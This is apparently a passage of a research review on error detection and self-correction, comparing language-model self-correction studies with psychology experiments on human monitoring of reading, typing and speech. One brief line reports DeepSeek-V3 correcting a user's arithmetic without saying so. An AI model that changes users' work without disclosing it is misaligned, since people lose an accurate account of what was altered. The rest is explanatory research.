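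GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions and didn't measure false alarms. False alarms can happen even with trivial questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. It rejected most of the small sums in the test.

Li also had the models locate their own errors, then gave them these locations as hints. Claude 3 Haiku's corrections fell from 43 to 19 and GPT-3.5's from 45 to 26, while DeepSeek's rose from 5 to 8. Tyen and colleagues did find a benefit, but they supplied the true location, whereas a model's own guess may direct it to the wrong step.

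DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Yin Li suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix than slips in arithmetic. This is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be from about 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models.

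Fresh attempts may also explain much of the improvement that Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions, four at a time, for a test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' questions had to be clear, fairly simple and not copied from existing versions of the test.

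Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found a fault. The model that wrote it then explained the failure, wrote itself advice, and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Because the judges had already picked out the failures, the models could not spoil good questions by revising them. GPT-4's right answers were similarly protected when Huang and colleagues used the answer key. Asking for a replacement without any advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

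When a retry failed, it had the same kind of fault as the original 85% of the time. Some faults were so common that chance alone would have produced a match about 75% of the time, so the 85% rate is not strong evidence that the models weren't using their own criticism. Weatherhead and colleagues have better evidence that the criticism added little than that the models were especially prone to repeat a fault.

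### Counting gains and losses

Whether a check raises accuracy depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it spoils. Suppose a model starts with accuracy a and revises only the answers that it flags. Let

- d be the share of wrong answers it flags (the detection rate),
- r be the share of those flagged wrong answers that it repairs,
- f be the share of right answers it flags (the false-alarm rate), and
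- h be the share of those false alarms in which it replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

The model loses a fraction fh of its right answers, which leaves a(1 − fh). It also fixes a fraction dr of its wrong answers, which adds (1 − a)dr. Its new accuracy is therefore

a(1 − fh) + (1 − a)dr.

For example, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right at first (a = 0.8). When it checks them, it flags 80 of the right answers as wrong (f = 0.1) and changes 48 of those to wrong ones (h = 0.6). It also flags 100 of the 200 wrong answers (d = 0.5) and corrects 40 of them (r = 0.4). It ends with 800 − 48 + 40 = 792 right answers, so accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.792, even though the model detects half of its errors and wrongly flags only a tenth of its right answers.

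A false alarm doesn't make the final answer worse if h is 0. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 13 as the sum of 5 and 8, then proposed 13 as the replacement.

The check breaks even when afh = (1 − a)dr, so it helps only if

f < (1 − a)dr / (ah).

The factor (1 − a)/a is the number of wrong answers for each right one. As a model gets more accurate, it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so the false-alarm rate has to be lower. With d, r and h as in the example, the limits are:

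| Starting accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 right ones | Highest false-alarm rate without a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 33% |
| 80% | 25 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 11 | 3.7% |
| 95% | 5.3 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.3% |

A stronger model may also be better at finding and fixing errors, which would raise these limits. But if Li is right that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix, the limits would be even lower.

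Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit the formula neatly, because it corrected more errors than it flagged. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version that avoids this problem by replacing 1 − fh with the share of right answers the model keeps, and dr with the share of wrong answers it fixes, whether or not it flagged them.

On GSM8K, self-correction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers (96.8% against 95.6%) but fixed a smaller share of its wrong ones (23.9% against 33.8%). At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates, it would still have lost 2 points, because it started with so few errors to fix.

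*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) includes two results that show why counting only the errors a model fixes can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%. The 70B model changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89.3%. At that starting accuracy, it could spoil at most 4.2% of its right answers without a net loss.

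Zhang tested 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ and a set of problems about inferring causes from correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Weak first attempts may also have inflated the gains on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy before revision was 21.7% in Zhang's experiment but 91.9% in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so a better first prompt or set-up may have avoided many of the errors that revision fixed in Zhang's.

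### Asking more forcefully, or more often

If models overlook too many errors, one might try telling them to be more critical. Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on three tests. The table gives its average rates, along with the starting accuracy at which these rates would make gains and losses cancel out:

| Request | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
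| Repeat the question | 90.9% | 29.3% | 76% |
| Encourage criticism | 67.8% | 48.7% | 60% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 79% |

The break-even accuracy is the share of wrong answers fixed, divided by the sum of that share and the share of right answers spoiled. The critical prompt fixed the most errors, but at these rates it would help only a model that was right less than 60% of the time. Zhang found a similar trade-off when testing five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ. Pushing models harder to change their answers turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least.

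*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula to repeated rounds of checking, assuming that the shares of right answers kept and wrong answers fixed stay constant. If the share kept is larger than the share fixed, as it generally is, each round moves accuracy closer to the break-even point without crossing it. In the example of 1,000 answers, the break-even point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.06), or about 77%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 79.2% and then 78.6%, while one that starts at 70% rises to 71.8% after the first round.

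In practice, the rates may change from round to round. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Liangming Pan describes a study in which all six models favoured their own output, more strongly with each round. Later rounds might therefore fix fewer errors than the formula predicts.

### Answers that are easy to check

Self-correction can work well when a model has a definite way to test its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on satisfiability problems, in which the model has to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. A suitable assignment can be hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of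 difficult reasoning tasks. Their counts of changed answers give the following rates for three of the models:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
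| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3.5% | 25% |

On satisfiability problems, the models changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones, so even Gemini, which started at 97% accuracy, improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such changes on these problems, but it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice questions. A model's false-alarm rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

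Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy answers were to verify in each sub-task of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Here too, models tended to gain more where verification was easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). Gains were also larger on sub-tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54), which suggests that a second attempt at a hard problem helps too. They didn't compare revision to taking a majority vote over fresh attempts, so voting might have produced some of the same gains without any checking.

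Gemini's gains outside satisfiability were smaller partly because it had fewer errors to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may also correct themselves while reasoning, before giving what the experiment counts as their first answer.

When a task has no clear right answer, a model asked to check its answer may change it almost every time. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

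## Do people check without being told to?

Psychologists found a gap between prompted and unprompted checking in people decades before anyone looked for one in language models. They first saw it in studies of how children memorise, and then in studies of how children and adults read. Most of the reading experiments test whether people notice mistakes in someone else's text rather than their own, so the closest comparison is with models answering flawed questions.

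### Having a strategy but not using it

In 1966, the developmental psychologists John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky had 60 children watch an experimenter point to several pictures. The children then had to point to the same pictures in the same order. On some trials the child first waited 15 seconds in a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an experimenter who could lip-read watched for whether the child said the names of the pictures. Nobody suggested naming them, and the task didn't require any speech. Only 10% of the 5-year-olds ever named the pictures during the task, although nearly all of them could do so when asked.

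Brown and DeLoache (1977), in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, explain that a child with what Flavell called a production deficiency doesn't use a suitable strategy unasked but can use it after training, and then performs better. A child with a mediational deficiency uses the strategy but gets no benefit from it. Both differ from lacking the strategy altogether, in which case telling the child to use it wouldn't work.

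Establishing a production deficiency therefore requires showing that children don't use a strategy on their own and that it helps them when they are told to use it. Observing that children don't name pictures to help themselves remember shows only the first. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell showed the second in 1967. When they told first-graders who hadn't been rehearsing to rehearse, the children remembered about as much as those who rehearsed on their own. But more than half of them stopped rehearsing once they were free to choose.

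The ages in the 1966 study have held up less well than the general pattern. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated it in 17 laboratories with nearly 1,000 children:

| Age | Never named pictures, 1966 | Never, 2021 | Named them on at least half the trials, 1966 | At least half, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 24% | 5% | 40% |
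| 7 | 40% | 7% | 25% | 66% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% | 65% | 77% |

The children in the replication had 16 trials instead of six, which gave them more chances to name a picture at least once. The extra trials can't explain why so many more 5-year-olds named pictures on at least half the trials. Starting school earlier might explain the increase, since preschool was uncommon in the United States in the mid-1960s.

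Whether a child uses a strategy also depends on how much effort it takes, so a child who can use one on request may still have good reason not to use it unasked. AuBuchon, Elliott and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from 934 of the children and found that 5- to 7-year-olds who could name pictures faster were more likely to name them without being told to. Many children in the replication struggled to keep up even when told to name the pictures aloud.

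Giving children a reason to remember something can lead them to use memory strategies that nobody has mentioned. In *Effect of Task Purpose on the Study Behaviors and Recall*, Reeve (1985) gave 96 five-year-olds two minutes to study ten pictures of objects. Some children were only asked to look at the pictures, some had to learn the names for a memory test, and others had to learn the names so they could collect the objects for a science demonstration. Reeve checked every ten seconds whether each child was naming, grouping or self-testing. Children preparing for the demonstration were doing so in an average of 5.8 of the 12 intervals, compared with 3.8 for those expecting a test and 2.2 for those only asked to look. A child's failure to use a strategy in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the child never uses it unasked.

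Brown and DeLoache also complained that experiments of this kind don't reveal what the children who aren't using the strategy are doing instead. The same problem comes up when the missing behaviour is checking. A child who doesn't report an error may have overlooked it, or may have noticed it and found a way to make sense of it.

### Contradictions that children let pass

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) studied checking directly by giving children in the third to sixth grades, aged roughly 8 to 12, short essays that contradicted themselves. In one essay, fish need light to see and there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, yet fish there recognise their food by its colour. The contradiction was explicit in some versions, and in others the children had to infer part of it.

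The children noticed explicit contradictions more often, but even 12-year-olds judged a sizable share of the essays with obvious contradictions to be understandable. Markman ruled out several simple explanations, since the children could remember the relevant statements when asked, could draw the inferences, and weren't generally reluctant to question the experimenter.

In later studies, Markman either had children repeat the contradictory sentences, so that they would have both in mind at once, or warned them that an essay had a problem. Markman concluded that to notice a contradiction, a child must store both statements, draw any necessary inference, bring the statements to mind together and compare them. Children of these ages could do all of this but often didn't do it spontaneously. This is a production deficiency, like that of children who can rehearse items to remember them but often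 don't unless told to.

The problems children find also depend on what they think they should look for. Markman and Gorin (1981) told some 8- and 10-year-olds only that there might be problems in the essays they were about to hear. They gave others examples of either false statements or inconsistencies. The specific instructions helped children find more problems, and shifted what they found towards the kind in the examples. The wording of a prompt has a similar effect on language models.

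These experiments rely on children to say what they noticed, and children may be reluctant to criticise a text. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, tried to reduce this reluctance by asking 20 sixth-graders to act as consultants on stories supposedly written by other sixth-graders. Each child silently read four stories, each containing a sentence that didn't belong. If the child didn't mention the sentence, the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions, starting with "Any comments?"

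The children mentioned 41% of the errors before being asked anything. They mentioned another 31% in response to the first four questions, the most pointed of which was whether everything made sense, bringing the total to 72%. Some of the children may have gone back over the story when asked, but others may have noticed the error while reading and waited for a chance to mention it. Winograd and Johnston concluded that they couldn't tell whether the children had missed the errors or just not mentioned them. The same uncertainty affects the unprompted scores of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

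Reading times avoid this problem because they don't depend on what children choose to report. In *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, Zabrucky and Ratner (1986) showed stories to third- and sixth-graders one sentence at a time. Both groups slowed down at inconsistent sentences, but the sixth-graders were more likely to look back at them and to report them afterwards. In terms of the four links from error to repair, the younger children evidently had an error signal, but it often didn't lead to a check or a report.

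### Adults miss contradictions too

Adults often miss problems in a text too. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981) describes a 1979 study by Linda Baker in which college students read six passages containing flaws such as an inconsistent fact or an ambiguous reference. The students knew only that they would have to answer questions later. Baker then told them that the passages contained confusing sections and asked them to find these, rereading if necessary. They correctly identified 38% of them.

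That figure understates how well the students monitored their reading. Their answers and recollections showed that many had reread the passage, made an inference that resolved the confusion, or decided the problem was too trivial to mention. Readers who repair a text automatically may have no error left to report. DeepSeek-V3 similarly corrected a user's arithmetic without saying so.

Baker and Anderson then looked for signs of checking during reading itself. They had 90 students read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, with keys for going back. In one passage, all industries in an economy were privately owned, but in the next sentence the government owned the textile industry. The students spent longer on inconsistent sentences and returned to them more often.

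Half of the students had been warned to look for inconsistencies, but they didn't read more slowly, look back more, or notice more of the inconsistencies while reading than the other students did. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions. If so, a warning helps mainly when people wouldn't otherwise check, and people who don't respond to one may already be checking or may not know how.

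Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave an even more direct instruction. They told 94 psychology students that texts could contain contradictions, showed them two examples, and asked them to write down any they found. Each contradiction was between the last two sentences of the text. In one text, the second-to-last sentence described frequent swings in voters' preferences, and the last introduced an explanation of "this stability" in their opinions.

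Some students read one-paragraph texts, and others read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the grammar of the final sentence. Some versions presented the contradictory information as already established, with a phrase such as "this stability", while others presented it as new, for example by ending with "thus stabilizing political opinions". After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. A missed contradiction with a rating of 3 or 4 counted as an illusion of knowing.

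| Text | Contradictory information presented as | Found the contradiction | Illusion of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already established | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph | New | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | Already established | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | New | 38% | 51% |

The students also reported contradictions in 17% of the one-paragraph texts and 30% of the three-paragraph texts that had none, so caution alone doesn't explain the contradictions they missed. Telling them exactly what to look for still left many contradictions undetected and led to a fair number of false alarms.

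Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of grammar to how readers connect sentences. When a sentence refers to something as already established, readers look for it in what they have read, and they notice the contradiction when they can't find it. When a sentence presents information as new, they tend to add it without looking for a match. Longer texts give readers more places to attach a statement, so they are less likely to compare it with the one it contradicts.

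This explains why readers miss contradictions, but not why they are confident that they understood. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption takes almost no effort and is usually reasonable, but it means that readers may feel they understand only because they haven't noticed a problem, without having checked for one.

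Students' ratings were slightly related to whether they found the contradiction. Across all four conditions, they gave a high rating to 80% of the texts whose contradiction they found and 68% of those whose contradiction they missed. A reader who reread only the texts rated 1 or 2 would therefore skip about two-thirds of the texts whose contradiction they had missed.

People can also miss an error in a single sentence even when they know the correct fact. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. This effect, known as the Moses illusion, depends on the wrong name being a plausible fit. People are much less likely to be fooled if the question is about Richard Nixon.

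Warnings reduce the Moses illusion but don't remove it. Erickson and Mattson had warned people that a question might have something wrong with it. Reder and Kusbit (1991) also asked people to point out distorted questions instead of answering them, and people still answered many as if nothing were wrong. Reder and Kusbit argued that people usually accept a partial match between a question and what they remember. This habit is useful in conversation, where speakers often get a detail wrong and listeners understand them anyway. People who are told to check have to work against the habit, and they don't know which word to check more closely.

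### Do readers lack the information or fail to compare it?

Markman's explanation depends on children having stored both halves of a contradiction. Vosniadou, Pearson and Rogers (1988) argue in *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* that they often haven't. On their account, the main problem is that children form an incomplete or inaccurate representation of the text, so there may be no contradiction in their minds to notice. If so, telling them to compare statements wouldn't help much, but making the text easier to understand would.

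Their first experiment tested 80 children in the first, third and fifth grades with stories. The children were better at spotting statements that conflicted with familiar facts than at spotting contradictions about unfamiliar ones. In a second experiment, with 30 children, this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for familiarity, so the first result may not mean that comparing two statements from a text is harder than comparing one statement with something already known. In both experiments, children who missed an inconsistency tended to recall the inconsistent information incompletely. Trouble comparing statements they did recall was less important.

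Adults show a similar pattern. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Psychological Science, 1992), readers who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither. Others explained the contradiction away. The study attributes both results to readers holding too strongly to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs.

Nishigaki (2000) found that fourth- to sixth-graders who were better at filling in missing words from context also detected more errors. This fits the representation account, but filling in a word also requires comparing it with the rest of the text, so the result is at most weak evidence against the other account.

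Recall is hard to interpret as evidence because noticing a contradiction may make both statements more memorable. Children who missed the contradiction would then recall less because they missed it. Zabrucky and Ratner did find that inconsistencies affected what children remembered. Their third-graders also slowed down at inconsistent sentences that they were less likely to report, which is hard to explain if they had retained none of the earlier information.

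Children who remember two statements well may still not notice that they contradict each other. *Children's understanding of logical inconsistency* (Ruffman, 1999) reports five experiments with 245 participants, using claims such as that a man was both tall and very short. Children under 6 remembered the claims well but showed no understanding that they were inconsistent, even when asked directly whether both could be right. Because asking didn't help, this isn't a production deficiency. The finding doesn't settle what happens in Markman's older children, who did have the logical ability.

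To separate the two accounts, an experiment would first have to establish that a child had stored both statements, for example by having the child repeat each one correctly. It would then ask some children to compare the statements and leave others to notice the contradiction unasked. The possible results point in different directions:

- If most children who have stored both statements notice the contradiction unasked, the usual problem is representation.
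- If they mostly miss it unasked but find it when told to compare, the usual problem is that they don't start the comparison.
- If they miss it even when told to compare, they either can't make the comparison or don't recognise its result as a contradiction.

The request would have to come after the text was out of sight. A warning beforehand could make children listen more carefully and store the statements better, so an improvement would fit both accounts.

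Each account probably explains some failures. The children in Markman's studies remembered the relevant statements, but many of the readers in the later studies didn't. The Moses illusion shows that people can fail to make a comparison even when they know the relevant fact well, though that comparison is between a question and something they already knew, rather than between two statements in an unfamiliar text.

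### Asking people to judge themselves changes what they do

Even a well-timed question can change what it measures, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Winograd and Johnston's study may show this effect. The children returned after a week to read two more stories, and both good and poor readers detected errors more readily the second time. They may have become used to the task, but in the first session they had also heard questions such as whether any sentences didn't fit, which gave them a fairly good idea of what to look for.

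Experiments on reactivity separate these possibilities by comparing people who make judgments with others who do the same task without making any. In a common version, people study pairs of words, and one group also rates how likely they are to remember each pair. In *A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning*, Double, Birney and Walker (2018) combined the results of such experiments and found that making the ratings improved memory for related pairs, such as "doctor" and "nurse", but had little effect on unrelated ones. One plausible reason is that people look for a connection between the words to make the rating, and the connection then helps them remember the pair.

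Reactivity can also worsen performance. Double and Birney (2017), in *Are you sure about that?*, asked people to rate their confidence while they solved Raven's matrices, a reasoning test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. Giving ratings improved performance among people who started out confident in their abilities and worsened it among those who didn't. The request for a rating contained no information about whether an answer was right, but it may have drawn the less confident people's attention to their doubts.

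A score based on requested judgments therefore reflects both the monitoring people were already doing and any effects of being asked. The difference between prompted and unprompted detection may come partly from ability that people weren't using and partly from a change in how they do the task. A control group that never makes judgments can show whether asking affects performance, but not how much the group was monitoring. To measure that, researchers need a method that doesn't involve asking, such as recording how long students spend on each sentence, as Baker and Anderson did.

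## How do people notice mistakes as they make them?

When people press a key, type a word or speak, they can compare the result with what they intended, unlike a reader checking someone else's text. In simple tasks, people often correct themselves before anyone could ask them to check.

### Corrections without feedback

The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt (1966) had people respond to a stream of signals, each calling for one of four or ten possible responses. Errors, and the responses that corrected them, came 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual.

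In 1968, Rabbitt asked people to react to their errors either by making the response they should have made or by making a single response that signalled any error. Without being told when they had gone wrong, people corrected their errors accurately, and did so faster than they signalled them. One explanation is that the right response was already on its way when the wrong one came out. If people had to notice an error before working out the right response, we would expect signalling to be faster, since it requires only noticing the error.

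People sometimes correct an error within 10 to 20 milliseconds of making it, according to Yeung and Summerfield's (2012) review, *Metacognition in human decision-making*. They may do this even when told not to, so this kind of spontaneous monitoring is hard to suppress.

Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee that sometimes acts before all the votes are in. The drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical account of quick choices, can work the same way. Evidence for one option raises a running total, evidence for the other lowers it, and the person responds when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

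Suppose the limits are +10 for the letter H and −10 for S, and the letter on the screen is S. Noise in the early evidence may carry the total to +10, so the person presses the H key. The evidence not yet processed still tends to favor S, and it can move the total back down to −10, at which point the person presses the S key. After a correct response, late evidence usually confirms the choice. People can therefore correct a mistake without a separate checking process, as long as the decision process continues after the response.

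If corrections depend on late evidence, cutting off that evidence should impair them. Rabbitt and his co-workers found that people monitored their errors less well when the stimulus was very brief or the next one came too soon. In a later experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people moved a handle towards one of two targets to show which way dots were drifting. The dots vanished once the hand moved, yet people sometimes changed course midway, more often from the wrong target to the right one than the reverse. They must have used evidence they had taken in but not yet processed when they began to move.

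### Conflict as an error signal

In the early 1990s, several laboratories using EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, described a brain response to errors. This signal, called the error-related negativity (ERN), is a negative voltage over the front and middle of the head that peaks around 50 milliseconds after a wrong response. Holroyd (2004) notes that the ERN starts before the wrong response is visible. Its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

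Researchers often study the ERN with the flanker task, in which people quickly identify the middle letter of a string such as SHS. *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993) found that the ERN was larger when people aimed for accuracy than when they aimed for speed, so even this very fast form of monitoring depends on what people are trying to do.

One early theory was that the ERN registers a mismatch between the response a person made and the correct one. That raises a puzzle, because a brain that already had the correct response could simply have given it. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2001 with the theory of conflict monitoring, which Yeung (2004), working with Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen, applied to the ERN. Conflict here means that two incompatible responses are active at once. With two responses, it is proportional to the product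 of their activations:

conflict ∝ (activation of H) × (activation of S).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the activations are 0.9 for H and 0.1 for S when a person wrongly presses H, so their product is 0.09. As late evidence for S arrives, H's activation might fall to 0.6 while S's rises to 0.6, which raises the product to 0.36. The product falls back to 0.09 once S is clearly more active than H.

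Measuring conflict doesn't require knowing which response is correct. When a person gets a hard trial right, most of the conflict comes before the response, while the options are still competing. When the person makes an error, most of it comes after the response, so strong conflict then is a sign that the response was wrong.

Conflict could also lead people to adjust how they respond. In some models, conflict after an error raises the amount of evidence a person requires before the next response, which would explain why people slow down after errors. More caution should also make people more accurate, but *People are more error-prone after committing an error* (Adkins, Zhang and Lee, 2024) reports that accuracy typically doesn't improve. Part of the slowing may instead occur because errors are rare and therefore distracting.

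An alternative to the conflict explanation is that the ERN is a learning signal that things have gone worse than expected. Yeung and Summerfield describe the debate as unresolved.

### Correcting an error without noticing it

People can correct an error without being aware that they made it. In one common test, they have to look away from a target that appears to one side, but sometimes look towards it by mistake. The 14 participants in *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* noticed only about half of these errors. They immediately corrected 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice, compared with 63.5% of the ones they did. Perhaps errors are harder to notice when they are corrected quickly.

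A later brain response, the error positivity (Pe), is more closely tied to awareness of the error. It is a positive voltage towards the back of the head, about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness* (Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois, 2011), people had to press a key for most signals but not for others, and press a second key if they realised they had made a mistake. A Pe appeared after the errors they noticed but not after the ones they missed.

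The Pe also seems to vary with how sure people are that they were wrong. In a study that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people made hard judgments of brightness and then said whether each had been right. Payments encouraged them to report errors either freely or cautiously. The results suggested that people reported an error when their confidence that they were wrong passed a threshold, which the payments shifted. The size of the Pe varied with this confidence.

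It is less clear whether the ERN depends on awareness of the error. Early studies found it equally large after noticed and unnoticed errors, which suggested that the brain registers errors people don't notice. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* calls this view a "prevailing dogma". *Error awareness and the insula* describes later studies in which people were less likely to notice an error when the ERN was smaller.

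Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, looked for error awareness without an ERN. They used a flanker task with three response keys and told people that the key for the surrounding letters was always wrong. On a third of the trials, a mask hid the middle letter from the start. People could not know the right answer on these trials, but if they pressed the key for the surrounding letters, they could still realise that they had made an error.

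Of the 33 participants, 21 noticed these errors reliably enough for analysis, and they reported 82% of them. Their recordings showed a Pe but no clear ERN. The conflict theory predicts this, because a hidden letter can't activate a correct response to compete with the wrong one.

It is not entirely certain that the ERN was absent in the masked trials. Those trials had no correct responses to serve as a baseline, so Dumsky and colleagues used correct responses from trials with a visible letter. They found no ERN when they used one set of visible trials as the baseline, but a small, statistically significant difference when they used another. They attribute this to differences between the baselines.

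Still, the experiment shows that people can recognise an error in a quick task without knowing the right answer. Having to judge every response may have raised the detection rate, though, an effect known as reactivity. Dumsky and colleagues point out that the Pe is generally larger when people have to report errors.

### Typists' fingers and typists' reports

Researchers can study error detection in typing without asking typists about it, because typists who notice an error habitually press backspace. Kalfaoglu, Stafford and Milne (2017) used this to study brain activity and error correction in *Frontal theta band oscillations predict error correction and posterror slowing in typing*.

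In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump went further by changing what typists saw on the screen. *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* (Yong, 2010) describes their three experiments. In the first, 22 skilled typists typed 600 words, one at a time, while the software secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The typists slowed down after their real errors, even when the software had corrected them, but not after the inserted ones. When questioned afterwards, most took credit for the corrections and accepted the inserted errors as their own.

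In the second experiment, another 24 typists had to say after each word whether they had typed it correctly. Their reports mostly followed the screen:

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Typing afterwards | Typist's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | The correct word | Slower | Took credit about 90% of the time |
| The correct word | An inserted error | Not slower | Took the blame about 70% of the time |

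In the third experiment, Logan and Crump told the typists about the manipulation and asked them to distinguish real errors and correct words from fake ones. The typists identified the inserted errors fairly well, but still took credit for about half of the errors that had been corrected for them.

Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors with two loops. The outer loop compares the word on the screen with the word the typist intended. The inner loop controls the keystrokes and checks them using feedback from the fingers. Typists' reports of their errors rely on the outer loop, so a misleading screen can make those reports wrong. The inner loop slows the fingers after an error, even when the screen hides it.

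Some evidence suggests that typists slow down around an error because they detect it, and not just because of whatever caused it. In a study that Stafford (2014) describes, typists copied 100 sentences without seeing what they typed. Before an error, the timing of their keystrokes became more uneven but their speed was normal. Their speed fell only at the error and just after it. The slowing therefore seems to differ from the lapse that precedes the error.

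In 2013, Crump and Logan asked whether slowing down after an error helps typists prevent the next error or correct the last one. They concluded that it mostly helps with correction, which they summarized in the paper's subtitle as "An ounce of prevention, a pound of cure". A slower keystroke after an error is therefore poor evidence, at least in typing, that the typist has become more careful.

Planting an error in a language model's reply resembles inserting one on a typist's screen, but the typist also has feedback from the fingers that contradicts the screen. The model has only the text, with no record of having written anything else.

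### Listening to one's own speech

Speakers also catch errors at more than one stage. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt, in work from 1983 and in the book *Speaking* (1989), proposed that people monitor their own speech with the same comprehension system they use to understand others. The system receives planned words through an inner loop and spoken words through an outer loop, when speakers hear themselves.

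The inner loop would explain why people sometimes stop partway through a wrong word. A speaker who says "turn ri– left" stops before anyone could be sure the word was "right". People also catch some of their errors when loud noise keeps them from hearing themselves.

Speakers leave many errors uncorrected, however. When Levelt had people describe patterns of coloured dots, they corrected only 46% of their wrong colour names. They were more likely to correct an error near the end of a phrase. Levelt took this to mean that speakers attend more to their speech once most of the planning is done. As with readers who don't report a contradiction, it isn't clear how many of the uncorrected errors they missed and how many they noticed but let pass.

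Levelt's theory implies that people who understand speech poorly should also be poor at catching their own errors. Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz tested this in 2011 with people who had aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. How well the patients caught their errors depended on how well they could produce words, not on how well they could understand them. Nozari and colleagues proposed that speakers detect errors from conflict between competing words during production, as in the conflict theory of key-press errors.

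This is good evidence that error detection doesn't rely on comprehension alone. But it doesn't rule out the outer loop, since speakers might use conflict to catch some errors early and still hear the ones they miss. In a third group of theories, speakers predict the result of a planned utterance and compare the prediction with what they produce.

### Slips and mistaken plans

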